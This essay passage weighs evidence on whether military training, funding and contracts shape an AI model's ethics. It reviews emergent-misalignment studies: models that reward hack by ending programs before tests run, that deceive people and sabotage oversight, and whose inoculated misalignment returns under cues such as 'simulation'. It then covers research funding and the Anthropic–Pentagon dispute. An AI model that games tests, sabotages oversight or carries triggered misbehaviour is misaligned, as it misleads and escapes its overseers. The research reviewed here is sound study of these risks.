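Training a model on insecure code is artificial, but reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing its task, can arise in ordinary training. For example, a model might end a program before the tests can run. In late 2025, Anthropic researchers studied models that had learned to reward hack in the kind of training the company uses for its products. Dubiński and colleagues report that the cheating led to wider misalignment, and that inoculation reduced this spread by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has since begun using inoculation in training Claude.

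In such a case, the trainers can use the inoculating line to tell the model that hacking is allowed on these tasks. That is more or less true, since they set up the exercise and accept what happens in it. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Yudkowsky's honest researcher.

Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect from reward hacking on real coding tasks. Their model did not become broadly misaligned, but it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more. Such a model might be worse for an army than one that praises Nazis, because its faults would be harder to notice.

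*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is more awkward for Yudkowsky, who had imagined a young AI relying on its programmers' sincere explanation of why a war was just. The researchers first trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then let it learn to hack on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. The documents did not prevent the spread of bad behaviour, so a general lesson that an act is acceptable may not protect a model when it learns to perform the act. The study used one model with four training runs per condition, so the result may not hold widely. If it does, having a model read every manual on the law of war would not be enough, and the examples of strikes in its training would need to include the legal reasons too.

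### What remains after the repair

Inoculation looks less complete when the test questions resemble the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues returned to the insecure code and asked Betley's eight questions twice, once plainly and once with a feature from those examples added, such as a request to format the answer as code or a note that the answer was for a class.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, questions resembling the training |
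|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good conversation | Below 0.4% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a stated good purpose | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The first row comes from the original experiment. The rows use different models and cues, so comparisons between them are rough, but in every row the model behaved worse when the question resembled its training. The last row is the control that seemed to show honest framing was harmless. GPT-4o trained on the same control set stayed below 0.5% under both kinds of cue, so not every model has this weakness.

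The cues that trigger the bad behaviour can be hard to guess. Some inoculated models gave misaligned answers when told to be "maximally truth-seeking". In another experiment, the inoculating line told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, and the opposite instruction sometimes brought the unwanted character back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a newer method that ties the bad behaviour to an invented word. With this method, mentioning a "simulation" still raised the misalignment score on unfamiliar questions from 0.17 to 0.33.

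An army would have difficulty avoiding such cues, partly because military staff often use the word "simulation". A model trained on targeting might also pass a general test at headquarters and then behave worse when used for targeting, the one setting that resembled its training.

Yudkowsky expected an AI that had fought in an unjust war to grow up, say "Oops" and get over it. Some models do recover easily. Wang and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, then removed all the misalignment they could measure by training it on 200 good examples. In Anthropic's study, however, safety training corrected the model's answers in chat but left up to 70% of the misalignment on some tests where it worked as an agent. In both studies, people retrained the model. Yudkowsky's AI would have had to notice its own mistake, and neither study shows a model doing that.

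### Models adapted for military work

Some companies already adapt models for soldiers. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) trained a small OpenAI model on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. The resulting model roughly matched GPT-5 on most of their military tests, and its scores on general tests, including one of truthfulness, barely fell.

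The training didn't make the model more willing to answer questions it might consider unsafe. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, tested models on 221 realistic questions of this kind written by US Army veterans. EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7% of them, and the model it was built from refused 97.0%. Among 31 public models, the share of questions answered ranged from 1.5% to 66.7%.

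The company then altered the model directly to make it refuse less often. This resembles the step Yudkowsky feared most, in which researchers change an AI that refuses to fight instead of arguing with it. The changes in test scores below are relative to the unaltered model.

| | Unaltered | Moderately altered | Heavily altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' questions answered | 3.0% | 69.5% | 93.1% |
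| Average score on military tasks | – | −2.0% | −14.3% |
| Average score on general tasks | – | −2.3% | −5.6% |
| Score on truthfulness test | – | −13.0% | −17.3% |

The fall in truthfulness stands out, especially since scores in school mathematics did not fall. GPT-4o also did worse on the truthfulness test after training on insecure code. But the test asks about popular misconceptions, so a model can do badly through confusion as well as dishonesty. The researchers examined wrong answers from the heavily altered models and found more faulty reasoning but no major pattern. They did not ask the altered model the kind of unrelated questions that exposed emergent misalignment. No published study seems to have done so with a military model, though the test would cost little to run.

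An army may not need to remove so many refusals. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tests public models on military law and doctrine, no model refused more than 1.7% of the questions. The veterans had chosen questions that were likely to provoke refusals, so the two rates are compatible. But the few refusals in ARMOR tended to concern serious matters, such as when troops may open fire and how they should treat detainees.

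The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 led several commentators to predict that military retraining would corrupt a model. In *Anthropic and the Department of War*, thezvi warned that trying to make an AI obey all orders risked emergent misalignment. Understanding AI's *the pentagon is making a mistake* raised the same fear about retraining Claude to spy on Americans or operate deadly autonomous weapons.

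The best evidence on obedience alone is more reassuring. Wang and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, with no examples of refusal. It gave some harmful answers in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but was not broadly misaligned. This training may still have removed some protection. When the team used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice, a reasoning model without safety training became substantially more misaligned than its safety-trained counterpart.

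*Emergent misalignment and the anthropic dispute*, a forum post, reports a small test closer to the uses in dispute, in which copies of a 6.9-billion-parameter model were trained on 3,000 examples each. Training on examples of strong disregard for privacy led to misaligned answers 11.25% of the time, compared with 0.25% for the original model. Milder privacy examples had no effect, and examples of rash autonomous action produced no misaligned answers. None of the examples involved weapons. The privacy result is a reason to worry about training for surveillance, but the test doesn't support the idea that training a model to act autonomously is enough to damage its ethics.

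### How much carries over to combat

Lawful force differs from insecure code in ways that could matter a great deal. The programmer in Betley's examples did not ask for a security hole and was harmed by it, whereas a commander who orders a strike on an ammunition store asks for exactly what the AI does. In that respect, combat is more like the control, in which the user asked for insecure code for a security course. But unlike the course, the strike can kill people who did not ask for it.

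Researchers also disagree about why the damage spreads, and their explanations suggest different risks. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity they link to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. If they are right, it would matter whether the training examples portray a disciplined soldier or a war criminal. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rejects the persona account. It reports that a question drew more evil answers the closer it was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. On this account, an AI trained on bad conduct in combat might become dangerous when asked about riots or prisoners but remain fairly safe when asked about recipes.

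Under either explanation, a model could process reports of atrocities without learning to commit them. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested harmful examples placed in a prompt, without further training. Broad misalignment rose when the prompt presented the examples as behaviour to continue, but not when it presented them as evidence to consult.

More importantly, Yudkowsky was writing about a mind that could examine its makers' arguments and repair its own morals. Nobody had designed and protected a comparable ability in the fine-tuned chatbots, so their failures and recoveries can't show whether his prediction about such a mind is right. The results are better evidence about the models that armies can buy.

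For those models, Yudkowsky was right that learning a harmful act need not corrupt a system, and that the context its makers supply can matter more than the act. The experiments don't support the special importance he gave to honesty, since invented reasons and even false descriptions also protected models, though not completely. People with the opposite intuition are right that a narrow lesson in harm can spread, sometimes widely. But the evidence doesn't establish that any training in the use of force must corrupt a model, because nobody has published the experiment that would test this. It would train copies of a model on the same strikes, with a lawful reason given to one copy and none to the other, and then question both about unrelated matters and about war.

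The result could matter in practice because of military secrecy. Armies often give orders without reasons, because the people carrying them out have no need to know. A training set built from such orders would contain a lot of unexplained harm, which makes it uncomfortably similar to the insecure code. Mission command is a better model because its orders are supposed to state their purpose. Including that purpose in the training examples might protect an AI's ethics as well as help it do the job, but the army would still have to test the AI under conditions that resembled its training.

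## How far a military funder shapes the research it pays for

An army that trains its own model decides what the model learns, but it has less control over research it only pays for. The argument that ethical AGI rules out military funding depends on how much control a funder has. It assumes that a funder gets the kind of system it needs, which is not generally true, since DARPA never got the machine intelligence it wanted from Strategic Computing. But the argument could rest on a weaker premise, that a funder can prevent what it doesn't want, such as a machine that refuses to fight. Preventing that is much easier than inventing intelligence.

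### Four routes of influence

A military funder can influence research by choosing topics, setting conditions on publication and use, affecting who does the work, and using results that anyone can read.

A military funder's influence is easiest to observe in the choice of topics. The Pentagon's technology chief told a congressional hearing about cutting a list of 14 priority technologies to six, including applied AI, to focus effort and funding (Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing* has the transcript). DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced a programme for AI problems that matter to national security but that companies neglect because they have no immediate commercial use (DARPA, *AI Forge*, 2026). DARPA (2026) plans to give university researchers access to frontier-scale computing and models, which may attract people who would not otherwise have chosen these problems. The University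 of Michigan is planning a computing facility with Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Rohde, a historian at the university, thinks it will similarly draw researchers and students towards questions relevant to nuclear weapons and away from other science (*What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?*, 2026).

The research topics a funder chooses can affect an AGI's ethics, but only indirectly. If a funder pays ten teams to study how to keep an AI obedient and one team to study moral judgement, whoever builds an AGI later will have better methods for making it obedient than for giving it moral judgement. The builder could still choose to use the one team's work.

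Conditions on publication and use can have a more direct effect. Carnegie Mellon University gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon, according to *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024). The university normally requires that researchers be free to publish, but it allows restricted work in semi-autonomous units and, by exception, in academic departments. Secrecy doesn't itself change a machine's ethics, but it stops outsiders from noticing if someone changes them. A contract that lets the funder demand changes to a system's behaviour could alter its ethics directly. Yudkowsky feared this, and the fear is more realistic for a development contract than for a grant to study a question.

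The selection of researchers may matter more than either, because it can shape the research without anyone giving an order or changing their mind. Suppose 24 of 100 researchers in a programme would object to removing an AI's ability to refuse. At each of three renewals, half of the remaining objectors leave and nobody else does. The programme then has 79 researchers, of whom 3 would object. If the funder now asks for a more obedient machine, very few of them will resist.

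A military can later use openly published research whether or not it paid for it. Steve Potter, a neuroscientist in Atlanta who built a robot controlled by living rat neurons, refused all military money, but The Village Voice's *Make Robots Not War* pointed out that the Pentagon could still borrow from his published work. Reading a paper doesn't let an army change the ethics of the system the paper describes. The army might use the paper to build another AGI with worse ethics, but turning down a grant would not prevent that.

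### What the Pentagon asks researchers to propose

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman studied how the Pentagon describes the research it wants. They started with 46,175 documents from the US government's public grants database, issued between late 2007 and late 2023. Of these, 9,292 came from the Pentagon, and the researchers kept the 7,187 that were PDF files. They made this collection searchable, grouped calls with nearly identical titles to find programmes that recur from year to year, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. They concentrated their close reading on three recurring programmes that the Pentagon labels basic research, and on the 101 results of a search for "AI" among DARPA's documents.

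Military funding for basic research can be less separate from military goals than researchers might hope. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invites "blue sky" research with no specific application in mind, but it also requires a connection to long-term national security needs. Its aims include training students "for the defense workforce". An Army call for basic research on laser sensing suggests that the results could help to aim artillery. Some programmes cover basic and applied research together, with little apparent distinction between them.

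Widder and colleagues also describe a recurring formula they call "one small problem". An official praises an existing method, names an obstacle to using it in war, and asks for money to remove it. For example, a 2021 call credits reinforcement learning with dramatic success at chess and Go, but calls its value for practical problems uncertain. The formula presents earlier spending as a success and gives a reason to continue.

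Researchers also influenced the Pentagon. Its funding calls mentioned particular techniques soon after they became fashionable in universities. In 2013, one social science call changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of a popular algorithm. Widder and colleagues therefore write of "mutual enlistment", in which the Pentagon and researchers recruit each other. The field also changed the Pentagon's view of deep learning, the method behind today's general-purpose models. In 2017 and 2018, the Pentagon dismissed deep learning in some calls for its "crippling fragility" and tried to steer researchers away from it, ruling it out altogether in several. A few years later, officials were writing as if its success were inevitable.

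Military interest in broad AI systems also outlasted DARPA's older programmes. A 2023 call for the Vannevar Bush fellowship suggested that neuroscience might help researchers "make giant steps towards general AI". But basic and applied research together made up less than 10% of the Defense Department's research and development spending in 2022. Basic research got about a third as much as applied, or less than 2.5% of the total.

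A grant call shows what officials hoped to fund, but not who applied, who won or what the winners did. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that a study of the contracts would deepen their work. They also selected documents by judgement, so they can't estimate what share of calls mention weapons. A scientist can add a sentence about artillery to a proposal and then do exactly what they had already planned, in which case the funder would not have changed the research. A stronger test would compare the later work of people who narrowly won a grant with that of people who narrowly missed one.

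In a paper that criticises military funding, Gururaja, one of the three researchers, thanked the military for partly funding his work, though not that project. This is a small piece of evidence that military funders do not strongly steer the researchers they fund.

### Why some researchers refuse and others accept

Benjamin Kuipers, an American computer scientist, spent 1977–78 on a DARPA-funded fellowship, working on how people and robots build mental maps of their surroundings. According to the summary of his essay *Why don't I take military funding?* in the University of Michigan's *Benjamin Kuipers*, he discovered that the main interest in this work came from military agencies that wanted intelligent cruise missiles, and decided that he did not want his life's work to contribute to war. Mackenzie's *A Focus on Trust* reports that Kuipers had been a conscientious objector during the Vietnam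 War and had become a Quaker, but his reasons weren't only religious.

Kuipers told The Village Voice about a "slippery slope" in colleagues' careers. A researcher starts with a project that is completely fine. By the time the grant comes up for renewal, students depend on it, and the programme officer asks for the same research with a military example in the proposal. At the next renewal, there is little money for pure research but some for applications the military needs. Later the researcher has to visit commanders and persuade them that the work will help in the field. After ten or twenty years, Kuipers said, the researcher has become a different person and thinks their younger self was naive.

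Kuipers accepts that some military-funded research is virtuous, and he doesn't condemn colleagues who take the money. He refuses even harmless military grants because, as he told Trinity News, "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful." He wants to show that a computer scientist can succeed without military funding, and he did so, supervising 37 doctoral students over his career, although he had to switch from mental maps to medical AI to find money. A student entering a field with fewer civilian funders might not manage the same switch.

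Joanna Bryson, another AI researcher, also began as a pacifist but came to the opposite decision. In 2008 the US Air Force's research office invited proposals on cultural variation. Her 2016 blog post *Why I took military funding* gives two reasons for accepting: the money would improve the use of computer simulations in social science, and a better understanding of other cultures might have prevented mistakes by American planners in Iraq and Afghanistan that led to many deaths.

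The core of Bryson's Air Force proposal was research on the evolution of language. An acquaintance asked how she could do work that might affect where a bomb falls. Bryson replied that her work might already be doing so, since anyone could download her open-source code. The acquaintance said this was why she studied the evolution of language, which she said nobody could use for good or ill.

Bryson also objected to some military research, and as a new researcher she took a job in England largely to avoid seeking money for battlefield robotics. She did not believe that reducing human involvement in war made the world safer. She and Kuipers therefore disagree less about weapons than about whether a researcher can take military money for one purpose without being drawn into others.

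Mathematicians had a similar dispute in December 2020, after Jade Master published an article calling on them to stop letting the military benefit from their work. Master's field was category theory, a very abstract study of mathematical structures. Leinster (2020), in *The Lie of “It’s Just Math”*, endorsed the article and summarised its four claims: the Pentagon wants access to the mathematical community as well as its results, no mathematics is too abstract to be useful to the Pentagon, the Pentagon wants its presence to seem normal, and it will lie to mathematicians.

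John Baez, a category theorist, replied with the example of a DARPA project that Baez had joined through a contractor, partly because it began with rescuing sailors who fell overboard in a yacht race. The focus later changed to combat search and rescue, which made Baez unhappy. One student left because he was uncomfortable working for the military and missed teaching. Baez eventually left too, though perhaps mainly out of frustration, because DARPA wanted quick solutions and the mathematics wasn't ready. The project still led directly to a new piece of theory.

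This looks much like the slope Kuipers describes, and also like selection, since the uneasy people left. But it also shows a limit to the funder's influence, because DARPA could change the project's purpose but couldn't make the mathematics useful on schedule.

Michael Shulman, who belonged to a team that had received $7.5 million from the Air Force, defended military-funded research by arguing that the US military did more good than harm overall and had to improve its technology because its adversaries were improving theirs. Leinster found that view of the military extraordinary, but agreed that the question was about consequences. Another commenter asked how a mathematician could refuse the Pentagon's money but accept other money from the same government. Leinster replied that researchers should think about the predictable effects of what they do, rather than about drawing lines or staying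 pure.

### Complicity, steering and normalisation

These disputes combine three arguments against taking military funding. Each requires different evidence, and only one has much bearing on whether a military-funded AGI could be ethical.

The complicity argument is that a researcher who helps a military shares responsibility for the harm it does. Potter kept a version of it pinned to a noticeboard: a scientist who takes the Navy's money is cheating if the work will be useless to the Navy, and responsible for the outcome if it will be useful. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) try to make the argument less accusatory by describing AI researchers as "implicated", meaning that they contribute to a harmful system and benefit from it without controlling it. In their view, these researchers need not feel guilty, but they have a reason to refuse military money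 where they can and to organise against the system.

Bryson's experience suggests the best reply, which is that useful open research contributes to military work whoever pays for it, and that researchers need not be ashamed of their responsibility if the result is fewer dead civilians. Opponents can answer that deliberately helping the military is worse than failing to stop it from using open research. That seems right, but it is a judgement about the researcher. An AGI could act well even if its makers were wrong to take the money, just as a hospital built with stolen funds can treat its patients properly.

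The steering argument is that military money changes the research. It is the only one of the three arguments that directly supports the premise that funders get what they need, and Kuipers and Baez both give it some support. The best reply is that steering is often weak and that every funder does it. Horgan's *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?* describes a 1968 DARPA grant for work very unlike weapons research, the political scientist Gene Sharp's study of how nonviolent movements can bring about political change. Sharp's books reportedly inspired movements that overthrew several governments.

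Horgan also gives an example to the contrary. In 2005 a defence contractor paid Horgan for ideas about fighting terrorism. The only idea the contractor rejected, as "too political", was to spread Sharp's writings among people who might turn to terrorism. A military funder may support unwelcome ideas as research but lose interest when someone proposes using them. That would be a problem for ethical AGI, because a machine's conscience is of little value if the funder will pay for it only as research.

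According to the normalisation argument, military funding makes military work seem ordinary. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia argue that even basic research brings universities and armies closer, so that people and knowledge move more easily into weapons work. By this reasoning, harmless projects count against the funder because they do the most to make its presence acceptable.

The usual reply is that contact changes both sides. In *My life as a NATO collaborator* (1989), Nathaniel Borenstein, a pacifist computer scientist, describes warning an officer that some of NATO's ideas were extremely dangerous. The officer invited him, saying, "If there are dangers, we want to make sure we know about them." Goertzel likewise praised the US military in 2009 for asking people of very different politics about battlefield AI. These examples show that officers were willing to listen, but not that they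 changed their plans. Baez thought that losing some "purity" may have been good, because it is easy to denounce what one has never had contact with.

### What surveys of AI professionals show

Selection would matter less if most AI researchers shared Kuipers's view, because a military would struggle to replace those who left. The best-known survey on this point suggests most do not, but it is old and small. In *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020), Aiken, Kagan and Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at US companies between March and May 2020. They got 160 responses, a rate of 4%.

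The main question was how people generally felt about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project. Of the 140 who answered, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. CSET noted that only 7% were extremely negative. The most common reasons to do such work were interesting problems and the chance to do good. The most common reasons not to were discomfort with how the Pentagon would use the technology and fear of causing harm.

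The survey included an experiment that varied the purpose of a hypothetical project. People were more willing to work on humanitarian relief than on battlefield uses or office administration. In an early version of the survey, people were also more positive about grants for basic research than for applied research, but only 42 people answered that question. This is weak evidence that the basic-research label reassures people, as Widder and colleagues would expect.

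People who had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts were more positive, especially if they had worked on the projects themselves. This could be because military work came to seem normal to them, or because people who dislike it tend to avoid such employers. Researchers would have to question the same people before and after they took the job to separate the two effects.

Even a random sample of 140 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The larger problem is that 96% didn't reply, and their views may differ in ways nobody can measure. Aiken and colleagues call their results only a first step. In 2022 RAND published a survey of software engineers that varied how close a military use was to the battlefield, how destructive it was and how much humans oversaw it. Most of the US AI experts surveyed did not oppose the Pentagon's basic mission or many of its uses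 of AI.

No survey of AI researchers from 2025 or 2026 appears to include comparable questions. A survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, released in May 2026, covered the public's views of military AI. The older results predate the military use of general-purpose models and the war with Iran, so they may be badly out of date.

### Military money for alignment research

AICRAFT is a hard case for all three arguments because it pays for work that is supposed to make AI safer. It is a small DARPA project, run by the technology company AE Studio, to help AI alignment researchers. In early 2026 AE Studio invited researchers to submit ideas that might otherwise go untested. It planned to choose six people and give each a team of engineers for a two-week pilot. Each researcher would spend about four hours and receive $1,000, and the most promising pilot might get three more months.

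An opponent of war objected that militaries are the worst possible users of AI and that an AI loyal to a military also needs firm moral principles. The project's defenders replied that the money was for basic research (category 6.1) and compared it with grants from the civilian National Science Foundation. They also argued that the Pentagon will build AI anyway, but less safely. They dismissed the demand for moral principles as a wish with no technical method for achieving it.

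The basic-research defence is accurate about the budget, but it doesn't show that the research is unrelated to applications. Widder and colleagues found that many funding calls labelled basic research named military uses. AE Studio hoped that AICRAFT's success would lead to much larger government investment, and promoted the project partly on the ground that armed forces cannot use deceptive or unpredictable systems. That is a respectable reason to do the work, but it is based on military use, so a defender can't rely on it and also treat the research as having nothing to do with applications.

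The complicity objection to AICRAFT is fairly weak. A method for detecting when a model deceives its operators could make a weapon more useful, but it could also prevent a massacre, and it would help civilian users. The normalisation objection is stronger, since one of the project's stated aims was to bring DARPA and alignment researchers together.

DARPA's influence on the research is hard to judge from a program this small. The six pilots get about 60 hours of engineering each, which adds up to about nine weeks of one person's work, and AE Studio chose the projects without limiting their approach. But any extension would go through DARPA, and Kuipers saw his colleagues begin to drift when their funding came up for renewal. One prospective applicant asked who would own the code and what could prevent the results from being published. The answers would be better evidence of DARPA's influence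 than the budget category.

The critic was right that aligning an AI with a military does not make it ethical. Research on keeping an AI under control helps whoever is in charge of it, so it contributes to an ethical AGI only if that person has legitimate authority and gives decent orders. But demanding good principles does not provide a method for producing them, as the defenders pointed out, and it is unclear whether a military would pay for such a method.

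### Paying for the ethics itself

DARPA has come closest to doing so with ASIMOV, a programme apparently named after Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots obeyed three laws. The programme, announced in the call for proposals *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. DARPA chose autonomous weapons as the test case because it considered them the hardest.

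The teams are to build simulated scenes, run existing targeting software through them and score the results against the Pentagon's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In a test based on the ammunition warehouse, one scene might show families 200 metres away, another might show them at the door, and a third might add smoke. In the first of two phases, DARPA planned to check how many situations a scoring method could cover and how much small changes in a scene changed its scores. In the second, the teams would have to shrink the method while keeping 90% of its coverage. DARPA hoped this would lead to a readiness scale like the ones engineers use for new technology.

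DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts in December 2024. One went to academics at Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). The New Republic reports that DARPA budgeted $5 million for 2024 and $22 million for 2025. These are large sums for philosophers, but the 2025 budget is less than 0.2% of what the Pentagon planned to spend on autonomy the following year. The philosopher Peter Asaro told the magazine that there were plenty of unemployed philosophers, but wondered how many would want to work for the military.

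Military funders can support some kinds of ethics research. They can pay for research into whether a machine follows the law of war, which suits an AGI bound by rules, and whether it stays under control, which suits one that answers to legitimate authority. Research on a machine's own moral judgement fits less well. DARPA limited the work to doctrine, law, rules of engagement and ethical standards that people can list, and it made adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the programme. A machine that refused a lawful attack because it judged the war unjust would presumably be rated lower under these criteria.

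The call is somewhat more open than that suggests. DARPA asked applicants to consider the principles of just-war theory, including those on whether going to war is justified, and planned a separate group of advisers to bring in views from outside military values. But a funder can ask a team to consider whether a war is just without rewarding a weapon for doing so.

ASIMOV does not build weapons or write their software, but its tests could still affect machines' ethics. If the Pentagon required a certain score before buying a weapon, companies would train their systems to reach it, and the people who wrote the scoring rules would have shaped the machines' conduct more than most of the engineers did. The most revealing detail would be how the rules score a machine that refuses an unlawful order from its own commander, because full marks for refusal would mean the military had paid for at least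 a limited kind of conscience.

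## Limits on military use in AI companies' contracts

If a developer doubts that a military will reward refusal, it can try to set limits in the contract instead. Anthropic did this with its Claude models, and in early 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon responded by trying to exclude the company from defence work. The dispute is the best public test so far of whether a military customer will accept a developer's ethical limits.

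### The two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, according to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers. The fullest public account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had fewer restrictions than the commercial policy but had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

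These limits were narrow. The surveillance limit did not protect foreigners, and it would not have stopped an investigator from using Claude to study one American suspect. The weapons limit is harder to interpret. Press accounts, such as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), usually describe it as a limit on "fully autonomous weapons". Bob Work's missile, which finds a tank on its own, is autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, but a lawyer could argue that it is not fully autonomous because a person chose where to send it. Under either wording, Claude could presumably still help the military kill people, for example by ranking targets for an officer who then approved each strike.

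The Pentagon had accepted these limits for some time. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then awarded it the July 2025 agreement.

### From negotiation to blacklisting

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services.

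Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December to March. Lin found that these private negotiations stayed respectful. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

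Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier to protect its systems. His other threat was to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods the country needs, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first would treat Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

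Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The war with Iran began on 28 February.

On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the formal designation later that day.

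### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin's court in San Francisco heard the challenge under section 3252, which Congress passed out of concern about attacks on military computer systems. That law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The appeals court in Washington heard the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers "any person", including anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system.

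Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The government's whole case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But Anthropic cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A new version must replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon tests it first. The government did not dispute this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that officials had mainly wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

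The appeals court reached the opposite result, refusing in April to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority found "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

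Much of the case concerned whether a supplier must intend harm to count as a supply chain risk. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and asked "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been concerned with hostile people who act by deception. She objected that, on the majority's reading, any contractor that can and will enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable is certain to be a supply chain risk.

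The courts also disagreed about motive. The title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reflects the appeals court's view that the company was excluded for rejecting contract terms and not for its speech. This matters for the argument about ethical AGI because, on that view, the Pentagon penalised the limits themselves, whereas on Lin's view it penalised a supplier for objecting in public and might have accepted some version of the limits had Anthropic kept quiet. Lin thought it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal once the public punishment was over. Michael's email supports that reading, though no draft in the published rulings shows which side was about to concede.

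On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. At the start of December, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin had struck down the wider boycott.

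### The case for leaving it to the government

The law already limits what a military may do, and voters can remove the officials who choose among the lawful options. Company executives such as Amodei are not elected. If a company can forbid a lawful use of force because it disagrees with the policy, it takes part of a decision that belongs to the public, however good its judgement. Another company might use the same power to stop the United States from defending an ally.

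The practical argument against these limits is that they make military planning less predictable. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the Pentagon and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier selling the military an essential system while keeping control over lawful uses of it. A commander planning an operation would have to guess how the supplier's lawyers understood "mass surveillance", and two suppliers might understand it differently.

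Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation. Even so, an officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company to answer the phone, so requiring a call for each exception would be a bad rule for air defence.

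### The case for letting the maker decline

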